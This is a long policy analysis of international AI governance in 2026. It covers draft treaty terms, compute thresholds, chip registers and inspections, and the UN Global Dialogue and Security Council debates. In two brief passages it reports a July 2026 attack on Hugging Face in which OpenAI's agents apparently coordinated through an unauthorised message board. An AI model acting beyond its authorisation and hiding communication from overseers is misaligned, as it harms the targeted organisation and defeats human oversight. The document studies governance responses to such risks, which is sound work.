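A breach clause also needs an obligation that somebody can be shown to have broken. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six US technology companies signed an accord stating that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that any government lawyer would strike out both words. Its writer helped negotiate agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.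 By law, the terms of those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

The agreement would need members beyond the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The entry-into-force clause would therefore have to require both countries to join before the agreement takes effect, which gives each a veto, and other countries would then have to join quickly.

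Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear energy, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would give states without frontier developers access to chips but little power. An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would set policy by consensus and could invite other governments to its discussions. These governments still have some leverage. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, admit AI products to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits. These countries could start without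 waiting for the United States or China.

It is also hard to settle in advance when the agreement should end. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty should end. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. As noted earlier, governments bargain less fiercely over terms they can revisit. But if developers expect the limits to expire, they can spend the period preparing to expand, and they will lobby against renewal.

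Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The period is based on how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, and is meant to let signatories resume work before an outsider overtakes them. But it also leaves the remaining parties only four months to respond when a major power leaves.

### A compute threshold and how it erodes

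A limit on training compute is easy to write: "Each party shall prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP." Developers can estimate a run's compute before they start, and the limit doesn't require a definition of intelligence or danger. Arms control agreements have set numerical caps before. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

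Agreeing on the compute threshold is harder. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Researchers also disagree about which computation to count, because developers now use a lot of it to improve models after the initial training and to run them.

Even a well-chosen number goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the computation needed to match a model trained at today's limit after *t* years would be

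10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

The same trend weakens the rule on chips. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, because such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table shows how long the cluster would take to train an equally capable model as algorithms improve.

| Years after the limit is set | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
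|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Shortly after the fourth year, training a model as capable as the largest one the treaty originally allowed would take less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which developers have to report their training. Anyone with about half a million dollars' worth of chips (at 2025 prices) could then legally build such a model without telling anybody. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, so a single discovery could use up nearly two years of the safety margin.

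One remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to review it every year or every couple of months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could therefore keep an outdated limit by withholding consent.

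Negotiators could reverse this default so that the threshold fell by two thirds each year unless the council agreed to stop it. A state that wanted a looser limit would then have to act, as it would under a silence procedure. But the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

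Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, including work on more efficient training methods and AI chips. This keeps the threshold effective but makes the agreement much harder to accept. Governments would have to restrict what scientists study and publish, and track people who work in neighbouring fields. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers, but they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

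An agreement could also set limits on the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the first industry threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Better algorithms would not erode such a limit in the same way, because a more capable model would score differently however little compute a developer used to train it. But inspectors can measure perplexity only once a model exists, and they would need access to it. Scher and colleagues would also prefer limits based on capability, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

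### How inspectors would check

Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. How well this works depends on what governments want to verify and how much a rival is willing to show.

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party has 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with the location, type and number of its chips. It then updates the register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Because very few companies make the most important components, inspectors could compare the register with factory output, and a shortfall in the register would suggest hidden chips. A rival could learn from the register how much computing power a country has and where to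 find it, though nothing about the country's models.

Registration could work fairly well today for new chips and large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The main gap is chips already sold, and China's growing domestic production may become another.

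Monitoring data centres would then show whether the registered chips stay in place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart describe joint monitoring of every entrance, with cameras inside to catch anyone adding, removing or modifying chips. They think governments could have the entrance checks ready in less than two years, since existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could use them. Inspectors would learn about a site's equipment and layout but little about its software. Measurements of power, heat and network traffic give some clues about what the chips are doing, but they are harder to interpret when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI and other chips.

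Checking what the chips compute is more intrusive. Scher and colleagues would require developers to submit their code, their data and an estimate of the computation before any training run above 10²² FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could ask for copies of the model during training, and the technical body could repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. This would detect oversized runs and forbidden methods, but it would also expose what companies and governments most want to protect. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away, but they could still remember what they had read.

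These checks work only partly today. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a finished model is answering customers or doing forbidden research. Chips that report their own use would reduce the need for on-site inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

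On-site inspections can test whether operators are cheating on the other checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends visiting only the largest clusters and examining randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering, so that inspectors see few trade secrets. If an operator has tampered with 1 percent of its racks, inspectors who examine 300 randomly chosen racks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This assumes that they recognise tampering when they see it.

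Random checks at declared sites cannot reveal undeclared sites, so a treaty would also need challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections and decides by consensus. Unless another article overrides that rule, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory.

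Whistleblowers might reveal what cameras and registers miss, especially secret research that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so a secret project would have to recruit from a small group. They propose banning retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and suggest that states offer asylum and money. Employees can already report wrongdoing, but they will have the least protection where the government runs the secret project. Governments may also see foreign rewards for whistleblowers as payment for spying, because whistleblowers can disclose anything they know.

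### A narrow agreement or a broad one

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted the US government to back "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports their reasoning that society may need more time to deal with new risks, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

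The letter does not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. It contains no threshold, inspection body or penalty, so people who want very different treaties could sign it, and governments could begin the technical work before agreeing on limits.

Governments could also start with a narrow agreement to notify each other of serious incidents and to test models together. The strongest argument for this is that it avoids terms the two main powers reject. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to model weights (the numbers that determine how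 a model behaves) or to training processes. Incident notices require neither limits on companies nor that kind of access. Breaking a narrow agreement would also do less harm than breaking a broader one, so a government could accept a higher chance of undetected cheating.

Negotiators have some practical experience to build on. British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the two countries are allies and both companies are American. The United States and China have discussed an incident line. Scholefield and colleagues write that the public may support stricter rules only after seeing concrete harm, which makes incident reporting a useful early step.

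Critics of a narrow agreement on incident notification object that a notice arrives after something has gone wrong. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control every use of it as well as further training. Meanwhile, chips would spread and the threshold would become less effective. A government could also sign an incident agreement, claim to have dealt with the problem and continue racing.

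The limited nuclear test ban of 1963 shows that a partial agreement can be possible when a full one is not. But the superpowers took another 11 years to agree on a cap for the underground tests it had left out. If better algorithms kept reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds each year, it would fall by a factor of about 177,000 in 11 years. That extrapolation should not be taken literally, but a sequence of treaties at the pace of the Cold War would probably be too slow for AI.

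Even Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, since they see no political will for their full treaty. A narrow agreement is therefore most useful if it creates something a broader one would need. A chip register or a shared testing method would make limits on training easier to adopt later, while a hotline would help little with that. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting modular agreements in advance, so that governments can adopt them quickly if a crisis changes what they are willing to accept.

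### What a facilitator could trade

The draft by Scher and colleagues already includes a version of the inspections-for-technology exchange described earlier. States that accept monitoring could normally buy AI chips, while sales to states outside the agreement would normally be refused. China, which faces American export controls, might accept more intrusive checks to get chips. The United States would give up some of its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and would probably demand strong verification in return.

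Equipment for making chips is harder to trade, because a country could join the agreement, build factories and then leave with years of production ahead of it. A facilitator could propose that countries given access to this equipment accept a longer notice period for withdrawal. States without frontier developers might agree to keep uncertified AI products out of their markets in exchange for seats on the council and guaranteed access to computing power. Each side could also give some ground on the length of the agreement, the number of inspectors at military sites and the starting threshold, since these are matters of degree.

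Other clauses depend on technical work that compromise can't replace. Governments can't rely on chips to report their own use until engineers make those reports secure. They also can't make starting or ending a pause conditional on proof of safety until somebody knows how to provide that proof. A facilitator can propose who should do this work and by when, but the parties would still have to agree on an interim rule.

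Scher and colleagues would switch off any AI chips that inspectors cannot verify, but countries with large data centres would probably reject this. If those chips could run freely, their owners would have little reason to help finish the verification tools. A possible compromise is to let unverified chips run existing models over slow connections and to forbid faster connections until the tools are ready.

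## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its co-chairs

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly UN meeting of up to two days where all 193 member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Pairs of ambassadors ran the talks that created it and have since run the Dialogue itself. Their record gives some idea of what facilitators can achieve when governments want a forum but disagree about what it should do. In a little over two years, they helped set up the Dialogue and a scientific panel, but neither body can limit what anyone does with frontier AI.

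### From the Compact to the 2025 resolution

Both bodies began as recommendations from an advisory group that Guterres set up in 2023, as IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains. Part of the case for them was that most countries had little say in existing arrangements. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, quotes a finding that only seven countries, all developed, were parties to every significant global initiative on AI governance. Many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue valued it mainly for the legitimacy of a forum open to everyone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*.

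Governments took up the recommendations in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology negotiated in 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia co-facilitated the Compact. That summer they put a revised draft under a silence procedure, but delegations objected and the talks continued into September. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact about UN interference in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

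The co-facilitators had not persuaded Russia. The text survived because the Assembly can vote on procedure and because a large bloc of developing countries preferred the existing compromise to reopening it. Russia could have stopped the Pact in a body that decides only by consensus.

The Compact committed governments to creating a panel and a dialogue on AI but left the design of both to a second round of talks. The Assembly was to approve the result before its session ended in September 2025. The next pair of co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, therefore had a clear task and a deadline. The Assembly adopted their resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, about two weeks before the session ended.

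The resolution required very little of anyone, which probably explains much of its success. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that the new bodies aim to help governments coordinate on some issues while avoiding others, and that military uses of AI are explicitly out of scope. Governments also decided that each Dialogue would end with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated text. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue describes this as "a deliberate design" that lets every country take part without the constraints of formal negotiation. Delegations don't have to fight over the wording of a co-chairs' summary, because it doesn't need their consent, but they also don't have to act on it.

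The list of themes was another compromise. It includes capacity-building and open-source models, which matter most to countries without large AI industries, as well as human rights and human oversight, which matter a great deal to European governments. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven themes. The list resembles a package deal in which each government conceded little, since accepting another's theme meant only agreeing to discuss it once a year.

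The Assembly's president launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. The programme in the United Nations' *High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) lists Spain's prime minister, Costa Rica's foreign minister and a senior Chinese diplomat among the opening speakers, but no American.

### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*. Guterres put forward a list of 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines,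 as the rules require one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus less than six months earlier, so its joining a consensus was weak evidence that it would support the next step. The vote still allowed the panel to start work, but it couldn't make the American government trust the panel's findings. A common account of frontier AI risks would be most useful if the countries with the leading developers accepted it.

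The panel warned in a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also warned that solid evidence may reach policymakers too late to use, as Stokel-Walker reports. The draft treaties described earlier differ over the same problem. The panel can make the choice clearer, but governments still have to decide whether they worry more about acting too late or about restricting harmless models.

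Timing also limited how much the report could help the talks. It came out five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva, so officials had hardly any time to study it, consult their governments and change their prepared statements.

The panel can also publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it published one in September 2026 on the July attack on Hugging Face, describing how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Such briefs give all delegations the same account of an incident while they are still discussing it, which especially helps those without their own specialists.

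### How the co-chairs chose the themes

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025) is dated 31 October, a little over eight months before the meeting. The co-chairs held thematic, regional and online consultations and received 1,532 written submissions. Other organisations also held discussions. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) records a two-hour meeting in New York in February, at which ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society groups discussed how to make the two new bodies work.

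IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A ministry with no computing power and few trained staff has good reason to ask for both before it asks for rules on models it can't build or test. As a result, the co-chairs could not expect governments as a whole to press hard for making frontier safety the centre of the meeting.

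The co-chairs arranged the seven themes in four clusters. One covered safe AI and the compatibility of national approaches, another covered open-source models and capacity-building, a third covered human rights, transparency and human oversight, and a fourth covered the broad theme of AI's social and economic effects. According to *Advancing Transregional Partnerships in Challenging Times*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the co-chairs reported that delegations had responded well to their zero draft on themes and structure. Even so, several titles changed between the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* and the final programme.

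| Part of the programme | Draft wording | Final wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | "societal, cultural and economic dimensions" | "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions" |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | "responsible and interoperable approaches" | "interoperability and compatibility of approaches" |
| Government plenary | "Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches" | "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches" |

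The new wording for the two clusters comes almost directly from the resolution. When a facilitator's own phrase causes trouble, they can safely return to words that every government has already accepted, because a delegation that objects has to explain why it agreed to them before. The change to the plenary title is more telling, because it added the benefits of AI and removed the word "governance", even though the Dialogue is about AI governance. It is unclear from the two versions who wanted this, but they suggest that even the titles were sensitive. The Center on International Cooperation writes that the first co-chairs had to deliberate carefully, including over the design of the clusters, to keep all member states on board.

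The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes* reports that the European Union also asked for child safety to be addressed explicitly and for a cluster title that included a "human-centric approach to the lifecycle of AI". It also wanted less time for plenary sessions and more for exchanges among governments, companies and civil society. The final title of the human rights cluster doesn't include "human-centric". The draft had set aside three hours on the second afternoon for sessions with all participants, but the final programme gave half of that time to government statements, contrary to the EU's request.

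A shortage of speaking time may explain the change. The draft allowed two and a half hours for government statements, all on the first day. At three minutes each, that would be enough for 50 speakers, but 163 countries sent delegations. In Geneva, the co-chairs had to continue the first day's speakers' list on the second afternoon. A universal forum has to let very many governments speak, and their prepared statements leave delegations less time to question each other.

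### What happened in Geneva

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted more than 3,000 participants, including six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher count of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Both figures are very high for a new UN meeting that wouldn't adopt anything. When the co-chairs invited people to help lead the thematic discussions, they received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to a letter from the United Nations (2026).

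Tammsaar had said that Geneva should be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The discussion was much more modest. Secretary-General Guterres came closest to proposing something specific on frontier AI. According to a UN transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired a thematic session on the second day, recalled his call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. His request is similar to the shared testing that could form part of a narrow agreement, but no group of governments had negotiated it.

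The governments' written statements showed how far apart they were. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the statements by Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI grounded in international human rights law. A government can leave a subject out of a short statement without opposing it, and Japan in particular would probably accept such language, but the difference does show which subjects each government chose to prioritize in its limited time.

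Speakers also said very little about where governments should deal with AI as a danger to peace or security. Most supported some coordination without saying which forum should do it. They agreed much more readily that every country should have access to AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains the concern behind this: advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China, so other countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control. Many have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

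The announcements followed the same pattern. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for capacity-building, and pressed for a global fund for AI. An online hub displayed more than 350 voluntary commitments and initiatives from governments, companies and other groups. UN agencies presented a catalogue of their own work on AI capacity. A UNESCO official said that it covered 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, and that only 87 of these initiatives involved more than one body, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. So even on access, where governments mostly agree, the UN still has much to do to organise existing initiatives.

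### What the co-chairs recorded

López and Tammsaar released an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They identified four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
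- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

None of the four mentions frontier models, thresholds, pre-release testing or incident reporting. A government could agree with all four and still oppose every clause in the draft treaties discussed earlier. Most of the non-governmental groups that made submissions had put safety first, but the common ground the co-chairs could record was much closer to governments' top priorities.

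The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". That is, governments disagree about what to govern, what to do first and which bodies should do it. These are most of the questions that a mandate has to answer before governments can negotiate an agreement.

The co-chairs listed human rights among the areas of convergence even though the written statements were divided over them. They could do so because the areas of convergence are their own observations, which no government had to approve. All governments had also accepted human rights as a theme in the 2025 resolution. The co-chairs could therefore describe a common direction without asking the Group of 77 and China to agree to it. This freedom is the main advantage of a chair's summary, but it makes the result fragile. If delegations have to negotiate the same sentence next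 year, some may put it in brackets to mark it as not agreed.

Protecting children was an easier subject. The EU had asked for it before the meeting, Guterres announced a pledge on it, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) highlights it among the recurring themes. A facilitator can probably make quick progress on this kind of subject, because hardly any government wants to defend harm to children and protecting them better doesn't give a country a military or commercial lead over a rival. Frontier AI differs on both points, so agreement on child safety is weak evidence that agreement on frontier models will follow.

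Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the summary, such as bans on AI that applies lethal force or enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the areas of convergence contains a ban. If the co-chairs had presented one as common ground, governments that reject such bans could have accused them of inventing an agreement, and the next co-chairs would have found it harder to win those governments' trust.

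Before the meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) proposed in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration* judging the Dialogue by its follow-through instead of its attendance. They wanted a short list of workstreams, named people from different regions to lead them, a reporting cycle and a formal way to submit outside evidence. The Dialogue does fairly well on the last two, because it meets every year, receives input from the scientific panel and accepts written submissions. But the outcomes the United Nations lists are pledges, networks and voluntary commitments, with no workstream on frontier safety and nobody responsible for one.

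### What the mandate leaves out

The Dialogue cannot negotiate binding rules, however well its co-chairs run it. An agreement on frontier AI would need a new mandate, either from the General Assembly or from a group of governments acting on their own. Some UN officials doubt that this will come soon. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

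The exclusion of military AI creates a different difficulty, because many of the worrying capabilities of frontier models, such as the ability, mentioned earlier, to find software flaws, have both civilian and military uses. A test of that ability that a company would use to decide whether a model is safe to release could also help a defence ministry decide whether the model is worth having. Chatham House asked in 2025 how the new bodies would treat such technology, and the answer will affect any common testing method. Governments do have some good reasons for the exclusion, since they already discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW, and several military powers would probably have rejected a resolution that opened their armed forces' use of AI to a yearly debate.

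The Dialogue could discuss the company's side of this example and leave out the ministry's. That might be enough for sharing reports of civilian incidents or comparing safety tests, but not for agreeing on a limit on training. A government that suspected a rival of training the same model for its armed forces would have no reason to accept a limit covering only companies.

These gaps also affect how much credit the facilitators deserve. The ambassadors who worked on the Compact and the 2025 resolution got two agreements through the Assembly in less than a year, and López and Tammsaar ran a large new forum without any major delegation publicly breaking with it. That is a decent record at a time when, as Chatham House observed, the United States was retreating from multilateral bodies. But it doesn't follow that the same methods would work on frontier AI. These agreements required little of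 governments, which agreed to talk, appoint experts and meet again but did not have to give up a lead over a rival or open a data centre to inspectors.

### The task for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the Assembly's president appointed as co-chairs Mutryce Agatha Williams, the permanent representative of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the permanent representative of the Republic of Korea. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the smallest UN members and belongs to the Group of 77, while South Korea makes advanced memory chips and hosted an earlier AI summit. The pairing is sensible because neither country leads in building frontier models, and together the co-chairs should find it easy to reach both the countries that want access to the technology and those that supply it.

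Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors, López and Tammsaar, who had to hold a meeting and summarize it. Williams and Cha must also hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as an input to the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The UN still describes the Dialogue as "not a negotiating forum", but the consultations alongside it will have to produce something governments agree on, so delegations that could ignore a line in the co-chairs' summary will now have a reason to argue about the wording.

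The second pair of co-chairs also have less time, with about 28 weeks between their appointment and the opening, compared with about 35 for the first pair before the opening in Geneva. The review in September gives them a few more months if governments are still deadlocked in May. In mid-November the Center on International Cooperation reported that the co-chairs were still shaping a roadmap for the months ahead. Until they publish one, delegations can't know when a first draft will appear or how many chances they will have to change it. The scientific panel could help by publishing its findings early enough for officials to use them in the consultations, which was hardly possible in 2026.

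The co-chairs' first big decision will be how many subjects to cover. If they start from the four areas of convergence, they can probably get a text on capacity-building and children fairly quickly, but it will add little to what governments accepted in Geneva. If they include frontier AI, they will face an objection from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned the UN Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Assembly could adopt a text by vote, as it did with the scientific panel, but an understanding that the United States rejected would leave out the government with authority over many of the leading developers.

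Before the first Dialogue, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a more ambitious roadmap across the first two meetings, with six outcomes, the first of which was a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. The first meeting's areas of convergence included nothing like this, so a complete framework by May looks unlikely. Williams and Cha could still propose a smaller step. For example, governments could ask the scientific panel to compare the methods that companies and national institutes use to test frontier models, and to report to the 2028 Dialogue on where the results agree. This would not require any country to accept a limit, reveal a model's weights or let inspectors in.

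Washington might object even to that, since it voted against appointing the panel. The co-chairs could then ask whether it would accept the same comparison from technical institutes it already works with. They could find out privately, before any draft exists, whether it objects to the panel, to the UN or to any shared account of how dangerous these models are. If it objects only to the panel, a change of wording might solve the problem. If it objects to any shared account, the co-chairs will have to leave frontier testing out or go ahead without the United States.

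## Divided blocs at the UN in autumn 2026

Governments need a mandate before they can negotiate on frontier AI, and two meetings in New York in autumn 2026 suggest they are far from agreeing on one. In September, AI company leaders asked the Security Council for international cooperation on safety, and the United States rejected global governance at the same meeting. In November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all 193 member states discuss economic and development questions, split over a Russian draft resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

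### The Security Council session in September

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September and convened a ministerial briefing on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, but according to the Center on International Cooperation, this was its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a loss of human control.

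The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why frontier AI belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that they could use for harm. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* gave another reason, that algorithms reacting to each other might one day start a war.

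The guest speakers made similar requests. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, along with fast incident reports. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman and Amodei had commercial reasons to ask for common standards, which would also apply to their competitors, but Bengio, an academic, made much the same request about incidents.

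Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company used a Chinese AI model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents during the July attack because comparable American tools had more restrictions (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). A government that wants easy access to powerful models could cite this as evidence that safety limits hamper defenders. Another could conclude that limits in one country achieve little while a rival's models lack them.

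White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected a global regulatory scheme, telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He urged international bodies to share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise. Shang and Tan (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that he also said rapid progress was no reason to pause.

Washington had reasons besides a lack of understanding. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and would stay there, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* says the administration also has a commercial aim, which is for other countries to adopt American technology and, with it, American standards. Global rules could therefore slow American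 companies and give rivals a say in standards that Washington hopes to set through exports. Shared technical work might answer Kratsios's point about understanding, but it would not address Washington's aims of staying ahead of China and exporting American standards.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and wanted governments to give development and security equal weight. He also accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). His requests were general and demanded little of China. They would not require it to show outsiders its model weights, a step Wilkinson and colleagues think it cannot accept.

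Russia's delegate, Alexander Repkin, wanted each state to decide its own controls on AI, which put him closer to Kratsios than to Fu. He also said international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Barrot wanted governments to write common rules within the UN, and British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband called for transparency from AI companies.

A Council resolution would have been very difficult after these speeches, because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto one. Still, incident reporting had some support on all sides. The United States and China were already discussing a system to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. This suggests that Washington objects less to exchanging warnings than to a UN body running the exchange. A facilitator could test that by proposing a common format for incident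 reports that governments would send through their existing channels.

### The Russian draft in the Second Committee

Russia introduced its draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The aim, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), was to take stock of the first yearly cycle of the panel and the Dialogue and to confirm governments' support for both. In its 13 paragraphs, the Assembly would:

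- affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI;
- call for technology transfer, stronger technical capacity and wider access for developing countries;
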